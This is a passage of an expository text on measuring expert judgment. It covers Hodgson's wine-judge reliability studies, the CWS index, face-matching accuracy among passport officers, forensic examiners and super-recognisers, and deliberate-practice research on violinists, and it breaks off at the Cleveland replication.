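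Radiologists' thresholds for calling a mammogram positive also make the findings on experience harder to interpret. *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (2004), a study of 124 American radiologists, found no evidence that volume or experience improved overall performance. The researchers suggested that both might instead change this threshold. In the Spanish study, radiologists over 45 had higher specificity but lower sensitivity than younger ones, and the same overall accuracy. The older radiologists would have looked better if the study had reported only specificity, and worse if it had reported only sensitivity.

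Differences in national practice make results harder to compare. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm put typical recall or false-positive rates at 9% to 10% in the United States and Canada, compared with 4% in Norway, and attribute the gap partly to fear of lawsuits, training customs and the example of colleagues. In *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases*, 16 American and 16 British radiologists read the same test cases. The British radiologists correctly cleared 88.9% of the healthy women, compared with 80% for the Americans. Caseload made no significant difference among the Americans, so it may not explain the gap. The Americans also used lower-resolution screens, which may have contributed.

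These problems also affect anyone trying to judge a single reader. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a radiologist has to read about 2,770 screening mammograms before an observer can be 95% confident that the radiologist meets American standards. In the practice studied, one year of records was enough to judge every radiologist's recall rate, but not their cancer detection rates.

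## Wine judges and measuring skill without an answer key

Measuring a mammogram reader's accuracy can take years of records, but biopsies and cancer registries eventually show which readings were correct. No comparable test can establish whether a wine deserved a gold medal, a student deserved a B or a burglar deserved two years in prison. Researchers can still test how consistent these judges are by giving them the same item more than once without telling them.

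### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who owned a small Californian winery, tested the judges at the California State Fair's wine competition in this way. He published four years of results in a 2008 paper, *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition*.

Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted a series of about 30 glasses served together, called a flight. The judges didn't know that three of the glasses came from the same bottle. Each judge scored a wine independently before the panel discussed it, and Hodgson used these first scores to exclude the influence of colleagues.

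On a scale from 80 to 100, a typical judge's scores for the same wine varied by about four points in either direction. A wine that got 91 the first time might get 87 or 95 the next. About one judge in ten consistently gave the same wine three scores within a single medal group, while another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine a bronze and a gold. Judges were more consistent on wines they disliked, so a competition may be more reliable at rejecting bad wines than at ranking good ones.

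Hodgson also found that the judges who were most consistent one year were ordinary the next. He took this as a sign that their good year had been luck.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the test was short. Suppose a judge tastes four wines three times each, and the true spread of her repeated scores never changes. Her measured spread will still usually fall between half and one and a half times the true spread. A judge who was somewhat steadier than her colleagues could easily drop to the middle of the group the following year. Hodgson's results are good evidence against a small elite of very reliable judges, but weaker evidence against modest, lasting differences.

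Conditions at a competition may also explain some of the inconsistency. A wine can taste different after a sweet one than after a bitter one, and judges' palates tire over a long day. The same judges might be more consistent with six wines in a quiet room. But competitions award medals under competition conditions, so the scores Hodgson measured still matter to buyers.

In a second paper, *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson proposed that a judge's agreement with herself should reach a weighted kappa of at least 0.7. Weighted kappa measures agreement, corrects for chance, and can penalise large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 0.7 means that a judge disagrees with herself 30% as much as chance would produce. Fewer than 30% of judges reached that score, both at the State Fair and in an Australian study by Richard Gawel and Peter Godden.

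In 2014 Hodgson and the statistician Jing Cao published a test of whether judges give similar awards to identical wines, and few judges at a major competition passed it. Many of those who failed had long careers in the wine industry, so organisers can't rely on a long career as proof of consistency. The study had no comparison group of beginners, so it can't rule out that experience helped these judges.

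### Medals from 13 competitions

If judges often disagree with themselves, results should often differ between competitions. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) tracked more than 4,000 wines across competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold medal winners also received no award in another competition.

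Hodgson found that winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning gold at another. Chance alone could explain the large number of gold medallists. If every competition gave gold to a random 12% of its entries, a wine entered in five competitions would have a 47% chance of winning at least one gold, and a wine entered in ten would have a 72% chance. A gold medal may therefore reflect how many competitions the producer entered more than the quality of the wine. Goode (2009), in *Are wine competitions reliable?*, called Hodgson's conclusions extremely discouraging.

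Range restriction may make the competitions look worse than they are, because producers presumably enter only wines that they think have a chance.

### Disagreeing with oneself and with others

Robert Ashton collected the evidence on wine judges in a 2012 paper, *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*. Reliability, the correlation between a judge's scores for the same wines on different tastings, averaged about 0.5. Consensus, the correlation between two judges' scores, averaged about 0.34. Both were lower than is typical of experts in the other fields he looked at.

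Low reliability limits how accurate a judge can be. Random error in a score can't correlate with anything stable about the wine, so the correlation between a single set of scores and the truth can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. For a reliability of 0.5, the limit is 0.71. This holds however we define the truth about a wine, whether as the average drinker's enjoyment or the verdict of an ideal critic.

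Low reliability also limits how closely judges' scores can agree. The scores of two judges with identical tastes and a reliability of 0.5 would correlate at only 0.5. The actual correlation is 0.34, about two-thirds of that, which implies that the judges' underlying tastes correlate at about 0.68. Inconsistency hides part of their agreement, much as it hid part of what Goldberg's clinicians knew.

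Livestock judges have the opposite problem. In a study of experts who rated pigs for breeding, individual judges were consistent, with an average reliability of 0.96, but their ratings correlated with one another's at only 0.50. Correcting for the judges' slight inconsistency raises that figure only to 0.52, so they disagreed mainly because they had different, stable views about what makes a good pig.

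A drinker can learn that a critic likes more oak than she does and allow for it. This works only if the critic's taste is steady, because she can't adjust for a critic who would have scored the same bottle differently an hour later.

### Trained sensory panels

Food companies and research laboratories also use tasters, but they choose and train them differently. A common screening exercise is the triangle test, in which a candidate tastes three samples, two of them identical, and must identify the odd one. Guessing succeeds a third of the time, so a candidate has to do clearly better than that over many trials.

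Those who pass then learn a shared vocabulary from reference samples. If the panel will rate bitterness, for example, the trainer can dissolve known amounts of a bitter substance in water and let the assessors taste a "2" and an "8". The assessors then rate each product several times, and the panel leader retrains or drops those who can't repeat their ratings.

Olive oil is unusual because a tasting panel's verdict on it has legal force in the European Union. Under the International Olive Council's method, a panel of eight to twelve selected tasters looks for specific defects, such as rancidity. An oil can be sold as "extra virgin" only if the panel's median score for defects is zero.

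Screening and training of this kind may well produce better judges than those at competitions. The trainer knows what is in the reference samples, so assessors receive prompt, accurate feedback, which competition judges almost never get. Screening also removes people who can't do the task, however long they have worked in the trade.

But the comparison is unfair because panels have other advantages. An assessor usually rates an attribute such as bitterness, which is easier to judge than quality. A panel also averages the ratings of about ten people, which reduces random error. Gawel and Godden found that even small teams of wine tasters were more consistent than individuals. Competitions could therefore make their medals somewhat more consistent by using larger panels, without training anyone, though this wouldn't settle what counts as a good wine.

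### The CWS index

Sensory scientists often check an assessor by comparing how well she tells samples apart with how much her ratings of the same sample vary. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a similar ratio as a general measure of expertise in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), and Weiss and colleagues later tested it on mental sums and putting. It is called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, partly after William Cochran, a statistician who used such a ratio in the 1940s to compare scales of measurement.

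Suppose a judge scores n items k times each. Let x be a single score, mᵢ the judge's mean score for item i, and m the mean of all the scores. Then

CWS = [Σ(mᵢ − m)² / (n − 1)] ÷ [ΣΣ(x − mᵢ)² / (n(k − 1))]

The numerator of the index is the variance of the judge's mean scores across items, which measures discrimination. The denominator is the average variance of the judge's repeated scores for the same item, which measures inconsistency. Weiss and colleagues multiply the numerator by k, the number of times the judge scores each item, which makes the index identical to the F-ratio in a standard analysis of variance. This doesn't affect how judges rank, provided they all score each item the same number of times.

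For example, three dermatologists rate photographs of three moles from 0 (certainly harmless) to 100 (certainly cancer). Each photograph appears twice, mixed in with many others.

| Judge | Mole A | Mole B | Mole C | Variance of the means | Variance of the repeats | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 72, 68 | 52, 48 | 28, 32 | 400 | 8 | 50 |
| Davis | 51, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 49 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
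| Evans | 80, 50 | 35, 65 | 50, 20 | 225 | 450 | 0.5 |

Clark's mean ratings are 70, 50 and 30, a variance of 400. Her repeated ratings differ by only four points, a variance of 8. Davis is even more consistent than Clark, but his index is low because he gives every mole almost the same rating.

Evans's ratings give no sign that she can tell the moles apart. Her mean ratings for them are 65, 50 and 35, but random ratings would also produce different means. With two ratings per mole, random ratings produce an index of about 0.5, and hers is about the same.

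Six ratings are far too few for a real test. An index based on six ratings has to exceed about 4.8 before it is clearly better than random, and the gap between Davis and Evans is meaningless. A short test can also produce extremely high values. If a judge happened to repeat every rating exactly, the variance in the denominator would be zero and the index would be infinite.

### Auditors, livestock judges and air traffic controllers

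In *Performance-based assessment of expertise*, Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues (2002) applied the index to older studies in which people had judged the same cases more than once. In one study, professional auditors and accounting students decided how much a proposed correction to a company's accounts mattered. The auditors scored higher than the students when the index measured their responses to net income, which is highly relevant to that decision.

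In the livestock study, four nationally known judges rated drawings of young female pigs. Two specialised in pigs and two in cattle, and the pig specialists scored higher on the index. All four had strong reputations, so reputation alone would not have shown this difference. With only two people in each group, the result is little more than an illustration.

A third study, on hiring, showed why the choice of feature matters. A low index is better for features that shouldn't affect a hiring decision, such as an applicant's looks. Experienced recruiters responded very little to these features, while students responded to them more.

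Air traffic control provides a stronger test because researchers can count how often a controller lets aircraft get too close together. In realistic simulations, professional controllers with higher CWS scores made fewer of these errors. Weiss and colleagues also describe experiments with simpler simulations, in which scores fell as the number of aircraft increased. Scores rose with training and kept rising long after the number of errors had stopped falling.

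The index may therefore be useful even where an answer key exists. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) point out that experts make too few errors for an error count to separate them. If ten air traffic controllers each have a perfect record, the records can't show which is best. But every aircraft takes a measurable time to cross a controller's sector, and the researchers calculated the index from those times.

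Weiss and colleagues didn't start out with crossing time, though, and acknowledge that it "eventually came to be recognized" as the best measure. A researcher who can try several measures has a better chance of finding one that matches known skill, so these results are less impressive than if the researchers had chosen the measure in advance.

Supporters of the index also cite studies in which it has separated professionals from others. In assessing patients for arm and hand disorders, for instance, ergonomists with specialised training scored higher than students and than members of other professions who regularly judge the same kind of risk. Regular practice didn't bring the other professions up to the ergonomists' level, which suggests that either the training mattered or people who choose ergonomics are better at this to begin with.

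Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, an independent team, had less success with CWS. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, they asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of weather scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores didn't differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the scores.

This result could mean that the index fails to detect the pilots' skill, or that flying doesn't make people better at rating these risks and the index is correct. Without correct answers for the scenarios, nobody can tell which. The favourable comparisons have the same weakness. A researcher who concludes that the index works because auditors outscore students must already believe that auditors are better judges, and Weiss and colleagues admit that this reasoning is circular. The mental sums, the putting and the controllers' errors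 are better evidence because they have a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation.

### A judge who is consistently wrong

A fourth dermatologist, Foster, rates the same photographs. He gives mole A 28 and 32, mole B 52 and 48, and mole C 72 and 68. His index is 50, the same as Clark's. Biopsies then show that only mole A is cancer, and that it is an unusually pale one. Foster had rated the moles by how dark they were, so he separated them reliably but gave the only cancer the lowest ratings.

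The main objection to the index, which Weiss and Shanteau raised themselves in 2003, is that a judge can score highly by responding steadily to something irrelevant. An essay marker, for example, could get an excellent score by counting words. The putting experiment had a mild version of this problem. Its index used only how far each ball travelled, so a golfer who reliably hit every putt 20% too far would have scored well.

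They reply that a high index is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. An employer can use it to reject Davis and Evans, but not to choose between Clark and Foster.

The necessary part follows from the limit that reliability places on accuracy. With two ratings per item, an index of q implies that a judge's ratings can't correlate with the truth at more than about

√((2q − 1) / (2q + 1))

If these indices came from a test long enough to trust, the upper limit on accuracy would be 0.99 for Clark and Foster, 0.45 for Davis and zero for Evans. Yet Foster's ratings run in the wrong direction. A low index therefore limits how accurate a judge can be, but a high index doesn't show that the judge is accurate.

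Even rejecting candidates requires care. Davis would be right to give three moles the same rating if they were equally suspicious, so the items have to differ in ways that matter. The choice of items also affects scores. A judge who sees one obvious cancer and two freckles will look far more discriminating than one who sees three borderline cases. Weiss and colleagues insist that candidates face essentially the same conditions.

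Judges may also recognise a repeated item and remember their earlier answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Favouring certain scores can have the same effect, because someone who mostly chooses between 85 and 90 will often repeat a score by chance. Wine judges and critics use some scores much more often than others. In one competition, the distribution of scores had peaks at nearly every multiple of five.

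### Agreement with colleagues

Where there is no answer key, the usual alternative to the index is to compare each judge with the others. In the putting experiment, closeness to the group's average had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy, compared with 0.68 for the index. Weiss and colleagues conclude that consensus can replace correct answers when people do the task reasonably well. The golfers all aimed at the same visible target, so their errors tended to cancel out.

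Errors don't cancel out if, say, two more dermatologists trained with Foster and rate the moles exactly as he does. The four judges' average rating is then 40 for mole A, the cancer, and 60 for mole C. Foster and his two colleagues are each 10 points from the average on both moles, while Clark is 30 points away. Ranking the judges by agreement would put Clark last, although only she was right. Her CWS score would still be 50 because it doesn't depend on the other judges' ratings.

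Experts agree most in some fields where they work from much the same information. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. Two economists who use the same government statistics and similar models will tend to make similar forecasts and to miss the same recession.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement because it limits how accurate they can both be. If two judges' scores correlate at r, they can't both correlate with the truth at more than √((1 + r)/2). That limit is 0.87 for the livestock judges, whose scores correlate at 0.50, and 0.82 for the wine judges, whose scores correlate at 0.34. As with CWS, a good result doesn't show that the judges are right, though a bad one proves that something is wrong with at least one of them.

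Using both measures would catch more problems than using either alone. Someone who disagrees with colleagues and has a low index is probably just erratic, but if the index is high, that person could be Clark or Foster, and it would be worth asking for an explanation of the ratings before rejecting them.

Few experts face such tests. Weiss and Shanteau (2012), in *Decloaking the privileged expert*, contrast athletes and plumbers, who have to keep performing well to keep their standing, with "privileged experts", who keep their standing despite mistakes because it comes from education or experience. They think people tolerate this because they wrongly assume that expertise in one task carries over to others. They propose certificates that cover a single task, require a performance test and expire. Expiry would matter for State Fair judges, because one who passed a consistency test one year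 could easily have failed it the next.

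## Passport officers, forensic examiners and people chosen by test

Passport officers decide every working day whether two photographs show the same person. Unlike the question of how good a wine is, this one has a definite answer, and researchers who took the photographs know it. People easily recognise their friends, so they expect to be good at comparing strangers' faces too. *Face Identification by Forensic Experts*, from the UNSW Sydney Forensic Psychology Lab, says that people are usually surprised by how many mistakes they make.

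### Passport officers in Sydney

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office during working hours. The officers averaged eight and a half years in the job, and some had more than twenty.

Thirty officers took a live test in which 34 students played applicants. A student handed an officer a card with a code number, and the officer typed the number into a laptop, which displayed a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one. The officer had ten seconds to accept or reject the photograph. The students couldn't see the screen, so their behaviour couldn't give the answer away.

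The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones. Real impostors may be harder to catch. The genuine photographs in the test were only a few days old, while a passport photograph can be ten years old. The experimenter also had only 17 students of each sex to choose a lookalike from, whereas a criminal can look for a better match or change their appearance.

The live test had no comparison group. Two years later, White and colleagues showed 84 pairs of photographs to 27 officers and 38 students. The two groups together correctly judged 71% of the pairs that showed one person and 89% of the pairs that showed two. The officers took much longer than the students but were not significantly more accurate overall. They were slightly more accurate on one of the four kinds of pair, those with a new photograph and an official ID photograph of the same person.

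Thirty officers also took the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of 40 pairs of faces. They averaged 79.2% correct, compared with a norm of 81.3%. White and colleagues call this a comparison with the general population, but *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* (Robertson, Noyes and colleagues, 2016) reports that the norm comes from 194 British police trainees. The officers also saw each pair for only six seconds, while people usually take this test at their own pace. The comparison may therefore be slightly unfair to the officers.

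Officers with longer service did no better on any of the three tests. The correlations between length of service and accuracy were −0.24, 0.00 and −0.11. With 30 officers or fewer in each test, the margin of error is nearly 0.4, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Some officers made no mistakes on a test, while others scored below 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Luck explains only part of this difference. On the Glasgow test, the standard deviation of the officers' scores was 10.4 points, and chance alone would produce about 6.4. Removing the effect of chance leaves a standard deviation of about 8 points in the officers' underlying accuracy, so a fairly good officer would get 87% of pairs right in the long run and a fairly poor one 71%.

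### Notaries with 2 to 48 years of experience

A larger study makes it less likely that the Sydney tests missed a benefit of long service. Papesh (2018), in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, tested 848 American notaries, who check the identity of people signing legal documents, along with 67 bank employees and 35 students. Each person compared 30 pairs of photographs online, with one photograph in each pair shown on a mock driving licence.

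The Psychonomic Society's *When experience does not lead to expertise* reports average scores of 76% for both notaries and bank employees, and 79% for students. The notaries had between 2 and 48 years of experience.

Papesh used a Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence by comparing how likely the results would be with and without an effect. The results were about 12 times as likely if years of experience had no effect on people's ability to tell matches from mismatches as if they had one. They were about 11 times as likely if the number of IDs checked each week had no effect.

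Ageing could hide only a small benefit of experience. Older participants were slightly less accurate (age and accuracy correlated at about −0.13) and had usually worked for longer (age and years of experience correlated at 0.45). If experience and accuracy have a correlation of zero overall, holding age constant would raise it only to about 0.07.

The study is less informative about the effect of checking many IDs, because many notaries check few. Papesh compared 318 professionals aged 30 to 50, and only 39 checked more than ten IDs a week. Those 39 were no more accurate than the professionals who checked none, but someone who checks ten a week needs about twenty years to check 10,000.

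### Sixty checks a day

Some Australian passport officers get that much practice in about eight months. Face recognition software compares each applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and displays the eight most similar faces. An officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant. A match could mean that the applicant already has a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) report in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* that officers average 60 of these checks a day.

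They built a test from real passport photographs and gave it to ordinary officers, to specialists who examine suspected frauds, and to untrained people:

| Group | Average years at the Passport Office | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 48 students and members of the public | None | 47.6% |
| 24 officers who review applications | 8.2 | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist facial examiners | 4.3 | 69.1% |

The ordinary officers had done thousands of these checks and were no better than people who had done none. The specialists were much better, although they had spent about half as long at the Passport Office. (Two of them had also done similar work elsewhere for more than 15 years.)

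White and colleagues explained the Sydney results by saying that officers rarely learn whether a decision was right. If an officer turns away an honest applicant, the applicant will complain, but an impostor who gets a passport won't report the mistake.

Learning is even harder because fraud is rare. White, Dunn and their co-authors cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, or 25 in every 10,000. In 10,000 applications, an officer with the error rates from the live test would miss three or four of the fraudulent ones and wrongly challenge about 600 honest people. An officer who accepted everyone would be right 99.75% of the time and would have little reason to suspect a problem.

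### Forensic facial examiners

Forensic facial examiners compare images for police investigations and trials, and usually have far more time for each decision than passport officers. In *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* (2015), White, Phillips and colleagues tested 27 examiners at a professional meeting at the FBI Academy in Virginia. They also tested 14 other attendees who didn't compare faces for a living, such as managers and technical experts, and 32 students in Sydney.

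The examiners had the highest average on every test. On the Glasgow test, a random examiner would outscore a random student about 78% of the time (d = 1.08) and a random colleague from the meeting about 70% of the time. On a harder test with 30 seconds for each pair, one examiner was about as accurate as the averaged ratings of two colleagues or four students.

Examiners still made errors on about 7% of pairs in both tests. They averaged 7.3 years of experience, slightly less than the Sydney passport officers, so an employer who looked only at years would not have guessed which group was better.

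Yates, Cavazos and Jeckeln (2024), in *Perceptual Expertise of Forensic Examiners and Reviewers*, found that forensic examiners beat untrained people on faces of their own race but not on faces of other races. Examiners were also better at seeing through disguises meant to make one person look like another, but not consistently better with disguises meant to avoid recognition, which many criminals use. The examiners didn't have their usual time and tools, so they might do better in real cases.

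Real images can also be worse than test images. In UNSW's *Study forensic examiners pass face matching test* (2015), White cautions that the people in his test photographs faced a high-resolution camera in good light, which people in surveillance footage often don't.

### Why examiners do better

Examiners may score higher simply because they try harder. Their colleagues at the meeting also scored above the norm on the Glasgow test, and in some conditions the examiners weren't significantly better than those colleagues. *Solving the Border Control Problem* uses this result to question studies that compare experts only with students, who may take part for course credit and lose interest when a task is difficult. But passport officers presumably want to do well too, and they did no better than students.

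The examiners' method is probably part of the explanation. They learn to compare faces one feature at a time, which is slow. When White, Phillips and their co-authors allowed only two seconds for each pair, the examiners beat the students but not their own colleagues. With 30 seconds, they beat both. Turning the photographs upside down reduced the examiners' accuracy less than the students'. That fits a reliance on details, because turning a face upside down makes it hard to form an overall impression but doesn't change the shape of an ear.

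Yet nearly all the Sydney officers had taken a short course on breaking the face into parts, and they did no better than students. Knowing the method is evidently not enough to make someone more accurate.

Natural ability could explain some of the difference. The Australian Passport Office had no formal selection process for its examiners, but people who believed they were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it. *Jack of all trades, master of one* tested 85 examiners of faces, fingerprints or firearms on the same four comparison tasks. Each group was best in its own field, as one would expect if training and practice matter. But the examiners also beat novices outside their own field, which suggests that they had a more general talent for comparing images or tried harder.

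Examiners also get help that passport officers mostly don't. Senior colleagues mentor them, discuss cases with them and point out their mistakes. To separate the effects of mentoring, method and talent, researchers would have to test people when they are hired and follow them for years, as White, Phillips and their co-authors recommend.

### Training courses

*Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) tested one of these explanations directly. It reviewed eleven courses used by police, passport and border agencies. All taught trainees to compare features, but fewer than half mentioned that the task is difficult.

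Towler and colleagues then tested four of the courses, with 236 practitioners and 152 novices. Most of the novices served as comparison groups. Everyone took face-matching tests before and after training. If a course worked, its trainees' scores should have risen more than the comparison group's.

- **Two one-hour online courses.** Sixty students took one course or the other, and 30 took a course on workplace safety. Neither face course improved accuracy.
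- **A half-day course taught in person.** The trainees were 204 staff of an Australian government agency, with an average of seven years in the role. They didn't improve either, even if they had never had such training before.
- **A three-day course for British police.** The 32 trainees improved on a version of the Glasgow test, reaching 93%. On images like those in their own casework they scored 72% after the course. A comparison group of 20 novices, who had taken one of the one-hour online courses and a lesson on classifying face shapes, scored 71%.

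After the half-day course and before the second round of tests, Towler and colleagues asked the trainees whether their accuracy had improved. Ninety-three per cent thought it had, compared with 31% of a group who had taken a course on resolving conflicts. Many agencies treat attendance at such a course as evidence of competence, and courts have accepted training as evidence of expertise. An agency that surveyed its trainees instead of testing them would conclude that the course was a success.

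These results make it unlikely that a few days of instruction produced the examiners' advantage. Examiners' training is longer than that and continues on the job, so the results don't show that it is useless.

### Super-recognisers

A few people are exceptionally good with faces without any training. Psychologists call them super-recognisers, and some police forces now look for them among their own officers. Robertson and colleagues tested four from London's Metropolitan Police. The four officers averaged 95.8% on the Glasgow test, and 90.3% on a harder one on which students averaged 73.6%.

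Four people are too few to show that selection works in general. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, studied the whole selection process in a large Australian police force. About 1,600 officers took three standard tests, and 38 super-recognisers recruited from this group then took ten more. As a group, the 38 were about 20% better than ordinary people at remembering and matching faces, and they equalled or surpassed the forensic specialists who already did this work for the police. Because the ten later tests were new, lucky scores in the first round can't explain the result.

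Some of the 38 were much better than others. Dunn and colleagues found that stricter entry criteria reduced this variation, though they also leave a force with fewer people to choose from.

Super-recognisers and examiners reach similar accuracy in different ways. Towler, Dunn and colleagues gave both groups a professional test of 20 difficult pairs of face images (*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, 2023). Accuracy in the table is the chance that a pair showing one person gets a higher "same person" rating than a pair showing two different people.

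| Group | Accuracy | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 16 forensic examiners | 91.0% | 8.7 hours |
| 37 super-recognisers | 88.0% | 1.1 hours |
| 106 novices | 76.2% | Not given |

The difference between examiners and super-recognisers was not statistically significant, but they made different kinds of mistake. Super-recognisers sometimes said with great confidence that two different people were the same person, which could help convict someone innocent. Examiners never did this, and they called nearly 10% of the pairs inconclusive, an answer super-recognisers hardly ever gave. A police force might therefore use super-recognisers to search hours of footage for a suspect and examiners to prepare the evidence for court.

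Many of these super-recognisers came from a screening of 1,600 people, probably the one Dunn and colleagues describe, so the two studies aren't fully independent. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) add evidence from another force, the Berlin police. They complain that the case for using super-recognisers in policing had rested on a single study with few forensic images and mostly civilian participants. Their own study drew on the whole force of about 18,000 and used authentic forensic material. Officers identified as super-recognisers by laboratory tests again did better as a group.

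### Test scores and length of service

In the Sydney study, 28 officers took both the Glasgow test and the live test. Their Glasgow scores correlated at 0.43 with how well they spotted false photographs in the live test, while officers with longer service were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The group was small, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Glasgow scores didn't predict how well officers recognised genuine photographs, probably because almost everyone did that well.

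Even so, a test of 40 pairs showed differences in skill that years of service had not shown. Allowing for luck, the officers who scored in the top quarter on the Glasgow test would average about 87% on a new version, compared with 79% for the whole group. None of the short courses raised accuracy by that much.

However, the test has to be close to the job. In Dunn and colleagues' study, super-recognisers kept only part of their advantage when identifying people by their bodies, and they were no better than anyone else at remembering where they had first seen a face. A police force that needs someone to identify a masked man by his build would have to test for that separately.

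## Deliberate practice in music and chess

The Sydney passport officers and the American notaries were no better at comparing faces after many years than after a few. The psychologist Anders Ericsson expected this pattern in most work. He thought that people reach high levels of skill through a particular kind of training, which he called deliberate practice, and that most jobs include very little of it.

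### Violin students in Berlin

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, studied 30 violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin, with an average age of 23. Professors named the students who might become international soloists, and ten of these made up the "best" group. Ten "good" violinists came from the same department. The other ten were in the music education department, which had lower admission standards, and would probably become teachers.

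Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin, typically at about age eight. Ericsson and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each student's total practice up to age 18, before the academy could affect how much they practised. The best violinists had averaged 7,410 hours, the good ones 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420. Ten middle-aged professionals from two leading Berlin orchestras had averaged 7,336 hours by the same age.

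To check the students' estimates, the researchers asked them to keep a diary for a week. Students had overestimated their current practice by about five hours a week, but those who gave higher estimates also tended to record more practice (r = 0.74). The diary can't show how accurately a 23-year-old remembers how much they practised at the age of ten.

*Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reports that the best musicians had accumulated an average of around 10,000 hours of practice by early adulthood. The writer Malcolm Gladwell made this number famous as the "10,000-hour rule", which Ericsson rejected. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) say there was no evidence for a magic number, and that winning an international piano competition probably takes about 25,000 hours.

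Ericsson and colleagues described a "complete correspondence" between the groups' skill and their average practice, but individual students' hours overlapped considerably between groups. Their test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 2,200 hours within each group, so a random student from the best group would have practised more than a random student from the good group only about 75% of the time.

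The study also doesn't show that practice caused the difference in skill. Talented children may practise more because they progress faster and win more praise. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design their research to test this possibility.

### Practice compared with work

Deliberate practice consists of tasks designed to improve a person's performance, usually by working on a weakness. The learner concentrates fully, finds out immediately how each attempt went, and tries again. In music, a teacher typically identifies the weakness at a weekly lesson and sets exercises to do before the next one.

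Practicing alone is tiring, and the violinists usually stopped after about 80 minutes. They rated it 9.8 out of 10 for improving their playing and 7.2 for enjoyment. They rated playing alone for fun 5.7 for improvement and 8.3 for enjoyment, although a listener might have trouble telling the two activities apart.

Ericsson and colleagues use baseball to show why doing a job is a poor substitute for deliberate practice. In a three-hour game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, and one or two of them test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, he can face several hundred and work on that weakness the whole time.

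People at work also have to do well straight away. A surgeon who tries an unfamiliar technique may harm a patient, and an accountant who experiments may miss a deadline, so both have good reason to keep using the methods they know. A job can therefore provide thousands of cases but few chances to try something different.

### Why people stop improving

Learners of an everyday skill such as typing have to think about each step at first. Within weeks or months they become good enough for their purposes, and the skill becomes automatic. Ericsson thought that most people then stop improving because they no longer pay attention to how they do the task. In a handbook chapter, he wrote that even proficient routine work may bring no further improvement, and that to improve, people have to deliberately try to change particular aspects of what they do.

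On this account, expert musicians keep their playing from becoming fully automatic. They keep in mind how a passage should sound, compare it with what they have just played, and adjust the next attempt. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition are valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. The theory adds that a professional might have both and still not improve, because she has no particular weakness in mind and isn't trying to change anything.

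Some old workplace studies support the idea that experienced people stop short of their limits. Typesetters with around ten years of experience improved their performance by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when they could earn a bonus. But a bonus can make people work harder without learning anything, so this is weak evidence for deliberate practice in particular.

A later study of pianists is more informative. Ericsson and Harwell report that older professionals had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours and young experts for 17,927, but the older group played no better. Much of the older pianists' practice had only maintained skills they already had. Practice over the previous ten years predicted performance better than lifetime practice did. The older pianists were in their fifties and sixties, so ageing may have cancelled some of the benefit of their extra practice.

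### The 2014 meta-analysis

In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of practice and performance, with more than 11,000 participants. *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, 2016) repeats their results as shares of variance, the square of the correlation between hours of practice and performance. The last two columns convert these shares into more familiar terms, assuming practice and performance follow bell curves.

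| Field | Share of variance | Correlation | Chance that the person with more practice performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 | 67% |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 | 65% |
| Sport | 18% | 0.42 | 64% |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 | 56% |
| Professions | Under 1% | Under 0.10 | Under 53% |

Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) reports that deliberate practice explains about 12% of the variance in performance overall, while Ericsson and Harwell quote 14%. A share of 12% corresponds to a correlation of 0.35, which is much higher than the correlations between length of service and accuracy among passport officers.

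The figure for professions is the most relevant to expert judgment, and it is close to zero. Whether that is evidence against the value of deliberate practice depends on what the researchers counted as practice.

### Repeating the violin study

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the Berlin study with 39 violinists in Cleveland, 13 in each group. They worried that the original interviewers might have known which students were the future soloists and unintentionally encouraged them to give higher estimates. In Cleveland, the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know that there were groups.

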